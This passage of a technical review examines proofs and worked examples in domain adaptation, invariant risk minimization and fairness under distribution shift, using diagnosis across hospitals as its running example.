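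Their claim that generalized label shift is also *necessary* needs more care. With I for mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another) and E for the hospital, the argument comes down to the identity

I(φ(X); E | Y) = I(Y; E | φ(X)) + I(φ(X); E) − I(Y; E).

Luo and Ren assume that the label carries at least as much information about the hospital as the features do, so the last two terms together are not positive. Then P(Y|φ(X)) must change whenever P(φ(X)|Y) does. But B's older patients have larger shadows, and if a shadow of a given size means the same risk at both hospitals, P(φ(X)|Y) changes while P(Y|φ(X)) stays fixed. Generalized label shift fails, yet the classifier is still stable. The assumption rules out this case, which is ordinary covariate shift. Luo and Ren defend the assumption by proving that it holds whenever generalized label shift does, but that does not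 justify it for representations without generalized label shift.

### Bounds for hospitals not yet seen

The results so far assume access to B's scans. In domain generalization, no scans from the target hospital are available, so a bound must relate several source hospitals to an unknown one. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, hold out one source domain and bound its loss by the average loss on the others plus two terms. The first term multiplies the change in each class's frequency by the loss on that class in the remaining domains, so a change in frequency adds little to the bound for classes that the model already predicts well. This is finer than the 2020 bound, which uses the worst class's error for every class. The second term uses an optimal transport distance to measure how far each class's features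 move.

To justify a practical training loss, Yeom and colleagues next prove a less informative bound. They show that the movement of the features is at most the sum of that loss, a measure of scatter, and the diameter of the feature space. But the movement is measured by an optimal transport distance that can never exceed the diameter, and the loss and scatter are never negative. The inequality therefore holds for every encoder, and it does not show that lowering the training loss reduces the movement.

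Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, treat the source domains as a random sample from a population of domains. Their bound has a term that shrinks as the number of source domains grows and as the domains' feature distributions become more alike. It also depends on the curvature of the feature space. This formalizes the intuition that training on ten hospitals should be better than training on two. However, they assume that every domain has the same labelling function on the representation, so that P(Y|φ(X)) is fixed, not merely P(Y|X). The reversed example violates this assumption even though its feature distributions match perfectly, so the bound cannot show that matching produces a stable predictor.

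## Proofs about predictors whose relation to the label stays the same

Given labelled scans from several source hospitals, a method can search directly for a predictor whose relation to the label is the same at every hospital, without matching the distribution of φ(X). The theory comes from causal inference. A label's direct causes keep the same relation to it in every domain where the mechanism that generates the label is unchanged. A feature that has the same relation to the label at every source hospital may therefore be one of those causes. It may also be a spurious feature that looks stable because the source hospitals are too few or too similar. Most of the limits proved since 2019 concern that possibility.

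### Why direct causes give a stable predictor

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, describe each domain by structural equations, which give every variable as a function of its direct causes and some random noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations. The label's equation is

Y = g(X_S, ε),

where X_S stands for the direct causes of Y, and ε is noise independent of them. Suppose the hospitals differ only through interventions on variables other than Y, so that g and the distribution of ε are the same everywhere. Patients with X_S = x then have labels distributed as g(x, ε) at every hospital. P(Y|X_S) is therefore fixed, however much the inputs change.

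For example, let X₁ be a patient's exposure to asbestos, Y the severity of the resulting lung disease, measured as a number, and X₂ the level of a blood marker that the disease raises. A hospital near a shipyard has more heavily exposed patients, but the same exposure still leads to the same range of severities. If a hospital buys a less precise kit for measuring the marker, a given marker level no longer corresponds to the same severity. X₂ is then a spurious feature, even though the disease does affect it.

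Indirect causes are less reliable predictors than direct ones. If dust made people ill only by scarring their lungs, giving one hospital's patients a drug that limits scarring would change how dust exposure relates to severity there, but not how scarring relates to severity.

Hidden confounding can break the argument. Suppose poverty, H, raises both exposure and severity but is not in the records:

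X₁ = H + U
Y = X₁ + H + ε,

where H, U and ε are independent and H has variance 1. If U has variance v, regressing Y on X₁ gives a coefficient of 1 + 1/(1 + v). That is 1.5 at a hospital where v is 1 and 1.25 at one where v is 3. The equation for Y is the same at both hospitals, but P(Y|X₁) is not. The problem arises because H affects X₁. If H affected only Y and the blood marker, the coefficient on X₁ would be 1 at both.

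Peters and colleagues proposed recovering the causal effect in such cases by looking for a number γ that gives Y − γX₁ the same distribution at every hospital, instead of running a regression. In this example only γ = 1 works, because any other value leaves a multiple of U in the difference. The method requires that a patient's hospital be unrelated to H and have no direct effect on Y. However, γ = 1 is not the best coefficient for predicting Y at either hospital, so under this kind of confounding the causal effect does not give a stable predictor.

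### A three-variable example

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the search for a stable predictor with three equations:

X₁ = N(0, σ²)
Y = X₁ + N(0, σ²)
X₂ = Y + N(0, 1).

Each N is a separate, normally distributed noise term with the mean and variance shown. The domain sets σ², which is 10 at source hospital A₁ and 20 at source hospital A₂. With exposure, severity and the blood marker as the three variables, there are three regressions to compare:

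| Inputs | Coefficients at A₁ | Coefficients at A₂ | Mean squared error at A₁ and A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

To derive the bottom row, treat X₁ and X₂ as two estimates of Y, with error variances σ² and 1. The best combination weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its error variance, so the coefficients are 1/(σ² + 1) for X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X₂. Regressing on X₂ alone gives a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + ½). Only the regression on X₁ alone has a coefficient that does not depend on σ².

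ERM on equal numbers of patients from A₁ and A₂ gives 0.0625 X₁ + 0.9375 X₂, which has a mean squared error below 1 at both hospitals. Suppose target hospital B has σ² = 10 but a much worse kit, so that the marker's noise has variance 100. ERM's error there is about 88, while the error from using X₁ alone is still 10. Distribution matching does not help, because the cause, X₁, has different distributions at A₁ and A₂, and a method that requires equal distributions would discard it.

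The mean of Y given X₁ is the same at both hospitals, but P(Y|X₁) is not, because the variance of Y around X₁ is 10 at one and 20 at the other. Arjovsky and colleagues allow interventions that change the label's noise variance, as long as the mean of Y given its direct causes stays the same. If the label can only be 0 or 1, the mean determines the whole distribution, so a fixed mean implies a fixed P(Y|X₁).

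### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues turned the stability of direct causes into a search procedure called invariant causal prediction (ICP):

1. For every subset S of the inputs, including the empty set, regress Y on X_S and test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals (the prediction errors) are the same at all source hospitals.
2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject at level α.
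3. Report the inputs that belong to all the kept subsets.

If P(Y|X_S) is fixed for the true set of direct causes, then with probability at least 1 − α, every input that ICP reports is a direct cause. ICP reports only the inputs that belong to every subset its test keeps. The test keeps the true set with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, every reported input must belong to that set. Mistakes about other subsets then cannot add a false cause, so the procedure needs no correction for the number of tests.

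For an illustration, change the example so that all the noise variances are 1, except that exposure has variance 1 at A₁ and 4 at A₂. With unlimited data, the four tests come out as follows:

| Subset | Coefficients at A₁ | Coefficients at A₂ | Residual variance at A₁ and A₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 and 5 | Rejected |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Kept |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 | Rejected |
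| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Kept |

X₁ is the only input in both kept subsets, so ICP returns only X₁. The pair is also stable because neither hospital has altered the marker.

The guarantee limits false discoveries, but ICP may still find nothing. With one hospital, or several identical ones, the empty set passes and ICP returns no causes. A weak test has much the same effect because it keeps too many subsets. Peters and colleagues proved that, in linear models with normally distributed noise, ICP can identify all the direct causes if each input has its own suitable intervention. One additional domain is enough if it changes the noise in all the inputs at once.

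The guarantee fails when the label's noise changes. In Arjovsky and colleagues' original example, the residuals from the correct subset, X₁, have variances of 10 and 20. The residuals from X₂ alone have variances of 0.95 and 0.98, which are hard to tell apart. With 200 patients at each hospital, tests of residual variance would usually reject the empty set and X₁ but keep both subsets containing X₂. ICP would then report X₂, the blood marker, as a cause of the disease.

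ICP also needs inputs that could plausibly be causes, and single pixels do not cause a diagnosis. Even 20 inputs give more than a million subsets to test.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) replaces the choice of a subset with the training of a representation. Arjovsky and colleagues require an encoder φ for which the same label head w is the best possible one at every source hospital. Among the pairs that satisfy this condition, IRM chooses the one with the lowest total loss:

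minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ φ) over φ and w,
subject to: w minimises R_e(w′ ∘ φ) over all label heads w′, for every e.

Here e runs over the source hospitals, R_e is the average loss at hospital e, and w ∘ φ means applying φ and then w. The problem has two levels because checking an encoder involves finding the best label head for each hospital separately. With squared error or cross-entropy, the condition holds exactly when the mean of Y given φ(X) = z is the same at every hospital where z occurs. A value that occurs at only one hospital imposes no constraint, so an encoder whose outputs reveal the hospital can satisfy the condition without being stable.

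In the three-variable example, suppose φ(X) = aX₁ + bX₂. The best coefficient on φ(X) is

σ²(a + 2b) / [σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b²) + b²].

This coefficient depends on σ² unless b = 0, in which case φ uses only X₁, or a = −2b, in which case the coefficient is zero. IRM therefore leaves two options, predicting Y from X₁ or always predicting zero. Predicting from X₁ has the lower loss, so two hospitals are enough for IRM to exclude the marker.

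The two-level problem is too hard to solve for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a penalty, IRMv1. The encoder outputs the prediction itself, and the label head only multiplies that prediction by a number w, which stays at 1. The loss is

Σ_e [ R_e(φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

IRMv1 penalizes an encoder if rescaling its predictions would lower the loss at some hospital, because the derivative of that hospital's loss with respect to the scale is then not zero. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative is the average of (φ(X) − Y) · φ(X). In the three-variable example, it is zero at both hospitals for the X₁ rule. For ERM's rule it is 0.29 at A₁ and −0.29 at A₂, so smaller predictions would lower the loss at A₁ and larger ones would lower it at A₂. Before the penalty, the total loss is 15 for the X₁ rule and 0.94 for ERM's rule. The X₁ rule therefore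 has the lower IRMv1 objective only if λ is above about 82.

### How many source domains IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models in which the inputs are mixtures of stable and spurious variables. If there are d inputs and φ retains r independent combinations of them, about d − r + d/r sufficiently varied source domains ensure that a predictor satisfying IRM's condition in those domains satisfies it in every domain. They called this number pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments.

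Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found exactly how many source hospitals IRM needs to ignore spurious features in a classification model. The label is 1 or −1, and each feature is normally distributed around a multiple of the label. The multiples are the same everywhere for stable features and vary between hospitals for the k spurious ones. If the scan is a linear function of these features, IRM's best linear solution ignores the spurious features when there are more than k source hospitals, apart from degenerate cases. With k or fewer hospitals, the solution uses the spurious features if the hospitals' vectors of spurious multiples are linearly independent.

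An example with two hospitals and two spurious features shows why. Suppose both features have variance 1. At A₁, one has mean 2Y and the other has mean 0, and at A₂ the means are swapped. Neither feature is stable alone, but their sum has mean 2Y and variance 2 at both hospitals. The sum therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, and IRM uses it alongside the stable features because including it lowers the loss. If the two means at target hospital B are −2Y and 0, the sum has mean −2Y and indicates the wrong label.

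In general, such a combination has k + 1 unknowns (k weights and a common strength), which must satisfy one linear equation for each source hospital. A nonzero solution always exists if there are at most k hospitals.

The two counts can be very different. Suppose 1,000 measurements are mixtures of ten stable and ten spurious features, and φ keeps ten numbers. Arjovsky and colleagues' formula then gives 1,090 domains, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold is 11. A real scan could have far more than ten spurious features, so even the lower threshold may be too high to meet in practice.

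If the scan can be any one-to-one function of the features, and the encoder can be nonlinear, having more than k source hospitals is no longer enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed an encoder that outputs only the stable features for scans resembling those of the source hospitals and all the features for other scans. With 100 spurious features, this encoder can differ from the ideal one on fewer than one in 200,000 source scans and have a tiny IRM penalty. At a hospital whose spurious features are far from those of every source hospital, it makes the same predictions as ERM for nearly all patients. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed there, almost every prediction is wrong.

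This proof shows that a predictor can score well on IRM's penalized objective without being stable, but it does not show that training would find such a contrived encoder. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the construction relies on source domains that barely overlap, which lets the encoder memorize them.

### A penalty that accepts an unstable predictor

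Kamath and colleagues found a simpler failure that affects IRMv1 even when the source domains overlap completely. The label is again 1 or −1, and X has two yes-or-no features, which can represent a shadow and a printed marker. The shadow agrees with the label for 90% of patients everywhere. The marker agrees with it for 80% of patients at A₁, 75% at A₂ and 10% at B.

The table gives each rule's prediction for patients with a shadow. For patients without one, the signs and the marker's role are reversed. The losses are half the mean squared error.

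| Rule | Shadow and marker | Shadow, no marker | Loss at A₁ | Loss at A₂ | Loss at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 as λ → ∞ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Exact IRM ignores the marker, as intended, but the IRMv1 solution relies on it more than ERM does. At A₁, patients with both a shadow and a marker have an average label of 0.95, so the IRMv1 prediction of 0.96 is slightly too high. Patients with only a shadow have an average label of 0.38, so the prediction of 0.29 is too low. The two errors cancel in the derivative, so multiplying all the predictions by one number cannot lower the loss. Using a label head that could adjust the predictions separately would reveal the problem.

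The failure damages the confidence of the predictions. The top three rules all classify patients by the shadow alone, so each still misclassifies only 10% of patients at B. But more data would not fix the failure, nor would more source hospitals where the marker agreed with the label at least 72% of the time. Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on Colored MNIST, a digit dataset with misleading colours, and found that IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM in the corresponding case.

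Sampling noise can also make a large penalty weight λ fail. In a version with three source hospitals, exact IRM and the λ → ∞ limit both find a good stable predictor from the true distributions. But when Kamath and colleagues changed the agreement rates by half a percentage point or less, as a limited sample might, only the zero prediction satisfied the condition in the limit. The weight therefore has to be large enough to exclude spurious features but small enough to tolerate sampling noise, and they knew of no principled way to choose it.

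Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, explain that the effect of strengthening a penalty depends on how the penalty grows when a spurious feature's weight in the model is small. Penalties on differences in average features grow with the square of that weight and can remove the feature completely at a finite strength, whereas penalties on differences in feature covariances grow with its fourth power and only shrink it. In their one-feature model, with a suitable choice of constants, a feature has a weight of 0.4 without a penalty. A squared penalty of strength 2.4 removes it, while a fourth-power penalty of the same strength reduces its weight to 0.12.

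A squared penalty can also keep the stable features if they disappear only at a higher penalty strength. However, this calculation assumes that we know how unstable each feature is. Wang, He and Cui note that we cannot determine this from associations observed in finitely many domains without further assumptions.

When several stable predictors exist, even exact IRM can select one that does worse outside the source domains. Kamath and colleagues constructed two predictors that each have the same relation to the label in every domain. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every domain. IRM selects the second because its loss is slightly lower in the source domains, but that loss rises towards 0.50 in other domains, where the inputs on which it is informative become rarer.

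### When ordinary training has the same target

If P(Y|X) is the same at every hospital, IRM doesn't need to remove any information from X. The encoder φ(X) = X satisfies IRM's condition because the best prediction from X is the same everywhere, and no other encoder allows a lower loss. ERM has the same target if the model class contains that best predictor. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that the two methods reach the same solution under covariate shift in the limit of infinite data, and found neither clearly better with finite samples.

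They found that when the shift involves confounders or variables that the label causes, ERM stays biased however much data it has, while IRM comes close to the desired predictor with finite samples if the model's equations are polynomials. This agrees with the three-variable example, where the label causes X₂ and P(Y|X₁, X₂) changes with σ².

In the modified example, only the variance of exposure changes, so P(Y|X₁, X₂) is the same at A₁ and A₂. ERM and exact IRM therefore both predict ½X₁ + ½X₂, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Using only X₁, the cause that ICP reports, would give an error of 1. If target hospital B measures the marker with a noise variance of 100, the error of the combined rule rises to about 25, while that of the X₁ rule is still 1. One cannot predict this change using the data from A₁ and A₂, because neither hospital has changed its kit.

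### Features with a fixed distribution within each class

The causal argument supports using the label's causes as predictors, but many diagnostic features are effects of the label. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends generalized label shift to several sources and defines conditionally invariant components as features that satisfy this condition in all source domains and the target. Such components arise naturally when the label causes the inputs and the domains alter only some of them.

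In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, this criterion selects X₂, whereas IRM selects X₁. X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1 at both hospitals, so P(X₂|Y) is fixed. The distribution of X₁ given Y has variance σ²/2, which differs between the hospitals. The regression coefficient for X₂ changes only because severity varies more at A₂ than at A₁, and reweighting can correct for that. X₂ is by far the better predictor if the kit stays the same, with an error of about 1 instead of 10 or 20, but X₁ is the safe choice if the kit may change.

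To find these components, the conditional invariance penalty (CIP) trains φ on labelled data from several sources and penalizes differences in P(φ(X)|Y) between them. The reweighted matching of Tachet des Combes and colleagues provides no way to check the class-conditional distributions at the target. CIP avoids this weakness by assuming that what is fixed across the sources is also fixed at the target. Wu, Chen and colleagues add weights to correct for different label rates. They prove that, under structural equation models, the resulting classifier's error at the target approaches that of the best classifier built on conditionally invariant components.

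The components can also help detect, without target labels, when other methods fail. Suppose a classifier built on them misclassifies at most 10% of each class at the sources, and therefore at most 10% of patients at B. If another classifier disagrees with it on 35% of B's patients, that other classifier must be wrong on at least 25% of them.

CIP can discard useful features. A feature that varies between the source hospitals might be very informative at B, and matching the distributions of one source and B might keep it. But matching can also keep what Wu, Chen and colleagues call a label-flipping feature, whose correlation with the label has opposite signs at the source and the target. Their method, JointDIP, matches new features together with the conditionally invariant components.

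In Johansson and colleagues' example with two measurements, the relation between x₁ and the disease is reversed at B, but matching x₁ alone does not reveal this. Matching the pair reveals the reversal once several labelled sources have established that x₂ is conditionally invariant.

### Using unstable features when the rule itself changes

If doctors at different hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria, even the label's direct causes do not give a stable predictor, because no fixed rule can be right for every hospital. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) still defends invariance as a better guide to truth than likelihood.

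Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, use unstable features to choose and weight the source hospitals' classifiers. Their method, LADDER, trains one encoder for diagnostic content and another for style, such as the look of a particular scanner. It fits a separate classifier for each source hospital using only the content. When unlabelled scans arrive from B, LADDER compares their distribution of styles with each source's, finds the K most similar hospitals and averages their classifiers, giving more weight to the closest. Style never enters a classifier directly, so it cannot act as a shortcut for diagnosing an individual patient.

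The approach assumes that hospitals with similar styles have similar diagnostic rules. That could be true if both depend on the age of the equipment, and false if scanners and diagnostic criteria vary independently.

### Recent results on domains and samples

Assuming that the encoders have recovered the true content and style, Jiang and colleagues bound the error in the averaged classifier's parameters by a sum of three kinds of term. The first comes from fitting each source classifier and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of patients at the smallest hospital. The second comes from estimating the style distributions at the sources and at B. The third is proportional to (K/m)^(1/s), where m is the number of source hospitals and s is the number of dimensions in which their style distributions vary.

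With K fixed, doubling the number of hospitals halves this last term if s is 1, but reduces it by only 13% if s is 5. Adding very small hospitals can make the bound worse, because their style distributions and classifiers are poorly estimated.

Kamath and colleagues prove the most favourable result on how many source domains exact IRM needs. They assume that X and Y take finitely many values and that the probabilities vary analytically with the parameters of the family of domains, so smoothly that any small piece of the family determines the rest. Almost any two source domains then identify all the predictors that satisfy IRM's condition across the family. Continuous variation is not enough, because the probabilities can follow one pattern throughout the observed range and a different one beyond it. For the scalar condition behind IRMv1, the proof requires source domains that fill a whole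 region of the parameter space.

*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) proposes that the number of samples ERM needs per domain falls in inverse proportion to the number of domains, down to a fixed minimum. The proof does not establish this, because its last step assumes that one rule fitted to the pooled data has a training error no higher than separate rules fitted to each domain, and the inequality goes the other way. If two hospitals have the same mix of patients but opposite labelling rules, any single rule has an average error rate of one half, yet Zheng's bound on the excess error falls to zero as the number of samples grows.

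## Proofs about a changing link between group and label

A model can treat men and women equally well at hospital A and unequally at hospital B because the link between sex and disease differs there. Some theorists who study this kind of dependence shift assume that the probability of disease given a scan and sex, P(Y|X,G), stays fixed while the link changes. Others assume that the distribution of scans given disease and sex, P(X|Y,G), stays fixed. If the disease rate within a sex changes, both assumptions can hold only when scans reveal the disease with certainty. Which kinds of fairness carry over to hospital B also depends on the assumption.

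### Fixing the chance of disease for each scan and sex

Zhao and colleagues, whose fairness paper introduced a training method called FEDORA, assume that P(Y|X,G) is the same in every domain while P(X) and the dependence between Y and G change. A group's disease rate is the average of this fixed quantity over the group's scans:

P(Y=1|G=g) = Σ_x P(Y=1|X=x, G=g) · P(X=x|G=g).

The rate can therefore change only if P(X|G) changes. Suppose half of all patients with a shadow have the disease, whatever their sex, and nobody with a clear scan does. At A, 40% of men and 40% of women have shadows, so 20% of each sex are sick. If 30% of men and 10% of women are sick at B, 60% of the men and 20% of the women there must have shadows.

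If half of the patients at each hospital are men, 40% of all scans show a shadow at both A and B, so P(X) has not changed. A distribution-matching method that ignores sex would have nothing to correct. The formula also limits how far the rates can move. No mix of shadowed and clear scans can give B's men a disease rate above 50%, so a higher rate would mean that B had kinds of scan that A lacked, or that P(Y|X,G) had changed.

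P(Y|X) can also change, which affects predictors whose only input is the scan, such as FEDORA's classifier. For example, a scan might mean a 90% chance of disease for a man and 30% for a woman. If men make up half of the patients with that scan at A and a fifth at B, P(Y=1|x) is 0.60 at A and 0.42 at B.

The best prediction from the scan alone is "sick" at A and "healthy" at B. A classifier that predicted "sick" at both would misclassify 40% of patients with this scan at A and 58% at B.

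The change of 0.18 is the difference between the sexes (0.6) multiplied by the change in the men's share (0.3), so it is zero if either factor is zero. But a dependence shift tends to change that share even when each hospital admits equal numbers of men and women. In the example with shadows, men make up half of the patients with a shadow at A and three quarters at B. Giving the classifier the patient's sex as an input would solve this problem, provided the hospital knows it at prediction time.

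### Fixing the scans for each diagnosis and sex

Asiaee and Aryan let the disease rate in each group change and keep P(X|Y,G) fixed. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, study the same assumption, which they call "conditional probability shift". In their illustration, 40% of older patients and 20% of younger ones have a disease in the source domain, against 50% and 10% in the target. With age groups of equal size, the overall rate is 30% in both domains, so a method for ordinary label shift, which is based on changes in P(Y), would detect no shift.

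Bayes' rule shows why this assumption conflicts with the previous one. For a patient in group g with scan x, the odds of disease are

P(Y=1|x,g) / P(Y=0|x,g) = [P(x|Y=1,g) / P(x|Y=0,g)] · [P(Y=1|g) / P(Y=0|g)].

If P(X|Y,G) is fixed, the first factor on the right is the same at both hospitals. A change in the group's disease rate changes the second factor, which changes the odds for every scan whose odds were neither zero nor infinite. P(Y|X,G) can then stay fixed only if every scan in that group determines the label with certainty. If the disease rate within each group stays the same, both distributions can stay fixed. As Teisseyre and Mielniczuk note, a change in P(G) alone then leaves P(Y|X,G) unchanged.

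The difference affects predictions for individual patients. Suppose the disease rate among men rises from 30% at A to 60% at B, which multiplies their odds of disease by 3.5. A scan that indicates a 50% chance of disease for a man at A indicates a 78% chance at B if P(X|Y,G) is fixed, but still 50% if P(Y|X,G) is fixed.

Read literally, Zhao and colleagues' model of the data is the special case where both assumptions can hold. They suppose that each input comes from a semantic factor with one value per label, a sensitive factor with one value per group and a style factor specific to the domain. FEDORA relies on recovering the semantic factor from the input. If an encoder can do that perfectly, the input determines the label, so the model does not fit scans that leave experienced radiologists unsure.

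### Which kinds of fairness carry over

If P(X|Y,G) is the same at hospitals A and B, a model that satisfies equalized odds at A also satisfies it at B. The model's prediction depends only on the scan and perhaps the patient's sex, so if sick women's scans have the same distribution at both hospitals, the model detects the same proportion of sick women at both. The same argument applies to the other three combinations of sex and diagnosis. Asiaee and Aryan prove this for any classifier that applies a threshold to a score, even if the threshold differs by group.

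Demographic parity has no such protection. Write π for the disease rate in a group, and TPR and FPR for the model's true-positive and false-positive rates there. The group's acceptance rate, meaning the proportion that the model predicts to be sick, is

π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR.

With a true-positive rate (TPR) of 0.8 and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.2, a rise in π from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the acceptance rate from 0.38 to 0.56. The acceptance rate changes by TPR − FPR, here 0.6, per unit change in π, so it shifts more for a more informative model. The proportion of patients with a positive prediction who are actually sick also rises, from 63% to 86%.

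These results depend on which conditional distribution is fixed. The next table uses the shadow example again, with a classifier that predicts disease whenever a shadow is present. This classifier detects every sick patient in every row. The disease rates at B are the same under both assumptions.

| Patients | Disease rate | Predicted sick | Sick, given a shadow | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
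| A, either sex | 20% | 40% | 50% | 25% |
| B, men, P(Y\|X,G) fixed | 30% | 60% | 50% | 43% |
| B, women, P(Y\|X,G) fixed | 10% | 20% | 50% | 11% |
| B, men, P(X\|Y,G) fixed | 30% | 47.5% | 63% | 25% |
| B, women, P(X\|Y,G) fixed | 10% | 32.5% | 31% | 25% |

The classifier satisfies both equalized odds and demographic parity at A. At B, the demographic parity gap is 40 percentage points if P(Y|X,G) is fixed and 15 if P(X|Y,G) is fixed. Equalized odds still holds at B only if P(X|Y,G) is fixed. If P(Y|X,G) is fixed instead, calibration still holds, meaning that a score equal to the chance of disease given scan and sex at A also equals that chance at B.

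Asiaee and Aryan recommend equalized odds where disease rates may change differently across groups. That advice is sound if the disease produces the same signs in new patients as in earlier ones. But if B's men are sicker because more of them have ambiguous scans, equalized odds is as fragile as parity.

### When demographic parity can survive

Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful classifier cannot normally satisfy demographic parity both before and after a change in disease rates. Let c be the change in a group's disease rate and D its TPR − FPR. The group's acceptance rate changes by c · D, so parity at both hospitals requires

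c_men · D_men = c_women · D_women.

If the disease rate starts at 30% for both sexes, the classifier's D is 0.6 for each, and the rate then rises to 60% among men alone, the result is a gap of 18 percentage points.

Their theorem has two exceptions. In one, D is zero in every group, so the predictions contain no information about the disease. In the other, the changes in the disease rates happen to have the ratio that balances the equation.

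The list is incomplete, because the classifier has to be uninformative only in groups whose disease rate changes. Suppose the men's rate stays at 30%, and a classifier with true- and false-positive rates of 0.8 and 0.2 predicts disease for 38% of them. If it also predicts disease for a random 38% of women, parity holds however the women's disease rate changes, even though the classifier is informative about men. The printed ratio does not always cover this case, because it divides by the change in one group's disease rate, which may be zero.

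A remark in the same paper gives a different condition for preserving parity, that every group's disease rate changes by the same proportion, but this is not sufficient. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women are sick, and the true- and false-positive rates are 0.8 and 0.2 for men and 0.92 and 0.32 for women. The classifier then predicts disease for 38% of each sex. Doubling both disease rates raises that share to 56% for men and 44% for women. Adding ten percentage points to both disease rates instead keeps the two shares equal, at 44%, because D is 0.6 for both sexes.

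The paper has a similar theorem for predictive parity, which requires people with a positive prediction to have the same chance of disease in every group. Its exceptions involve the classifier's error rates and an unspecified nonlinear constraint, but the exact condition is simple. After a positive prediction, the odds of disease are the group's prior odds multiplied by TPR/FPR. If men and women have equal odds after a positive prediction at A, they have equal odds at B exactly when the prior odds of both groups change by the same factor. The classifier's error rates cancel out if none of them is zero.

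### Corrections that use unlabelled patients

If P(X|Y,G) is fixed, scans from B with the patient's sex but no diagnosis are enough to update a model. Asiaee and Aryan's procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate each group's disease rate at B, as the reweighting method did for a whole hospital. With true- and false-positive rates of 0.8 and 0.2 and an acceptance rate of 0.56 for B's men, their disease rate is (0.56 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6.
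2. Multiply each patient's odds of disease by the ratio of the group's odds at B to its odds at A, which is 3.5 for these men.
3. Choose a threshold for each group so that the acceptance rates are equal, and choose the common acceptance rate that gives the lowest estimated error.

The last step needs an estimate of the error at B without any diagnoses from B. Within a group, the error rate is π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)FPR. The true- and false-positive rates come from A's labelled data, π comes from the first step, and the relative sizes of the groups at B can be observed directly. The estimate of π becomes less reliable as TPR − FPR approaches zero. Its error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of unlabelled patients, and in a simulation about 500 per group brought the parity gap below 0.05.

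In another simulation, two groups' disease rates changed from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%. The procedure reduced the parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020, while accuracy fell from 82.7% to about 81%. Equalized odds got worse, as the gap between the groups' true-positive rates and the gap between their false-positive rates added up to 0.15 instead of 0.03.

Adjusting the thresholds without correcting the odds reduced the parity gap to 0.023. This is expected because the correction never changes the order of patients within a group, so the corrected and uncorrected scores select the same people at any given acceptance rate. Demographic parity depends only on predictions and group membership. Hospital B can observe both, so it can enforce parity without assuming anything about P(X|Y,G). The assumption matters for choosing the acceptance rate and estimating how many predictions are wrong.

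Teisseyre and Mielniczuk estimate the target disease rates by expectation–maximization, which starts from a guess at the rates, computes each target patient's corrected chance of disease, re-estimates the rates from those chances and repeats. They fit a regression for P(Y|G), so G can contain several characteristics, including numerical ones such as exact age. They prove that no iteration makes the model fit the unlabelled data worse, but this does not guarantee that the estimates end at the true rates.

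They tested the method on intensive-care records, resampled so that chronic lung disease affected 10% of patients in both age groups in the source data but 80% of the older group in the target data. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, was 0.52 without correction, at most 0.64 with methods for ordinary label shift, and 0.84 with their method. If the age groups are the same size, however, predicting disease for every older patient would score about 0.85, so the gain may come mostly from learning that older patients usually have the disease in the target data.

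Applying the correction when P(Y|X,G) is the fixed quantity can cause large errors. In the second and third rows of the table, 60% of B's men and 20% of its women have shadows. The first step would estimate the men's disease rate as (0.60 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 47%, when the true rate is 30%. The correction would then raise the estimated chance of disease for a man with a shadow from the correct 50% to 78%.

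For women the formula gives a negative disease rate, because fewer of them have shadows than the false-positive rate alone would produce. Software that replaced the negative rate with zero would classify every woman with a shadow as healthy, although half of them are sick. The negative rate is a sign that the assumption is wrong, but the men's 47% looks plausible.

### The cost of parity in accuracy

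Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on what demographic parity costs. Both also worked on the domain adaptation paper with the reversed labels, and the mathematics is closely related. If ε is the error rate in a group, every classifier satisfies

ε_men + ε_women ≥ |P(Y=1|men) − P(Y=1|women)| − parity gap.

The proof is the elementary argument that earlier gave a minimum total error of 0.4 for two hospitals, with groups in place of hospitals.

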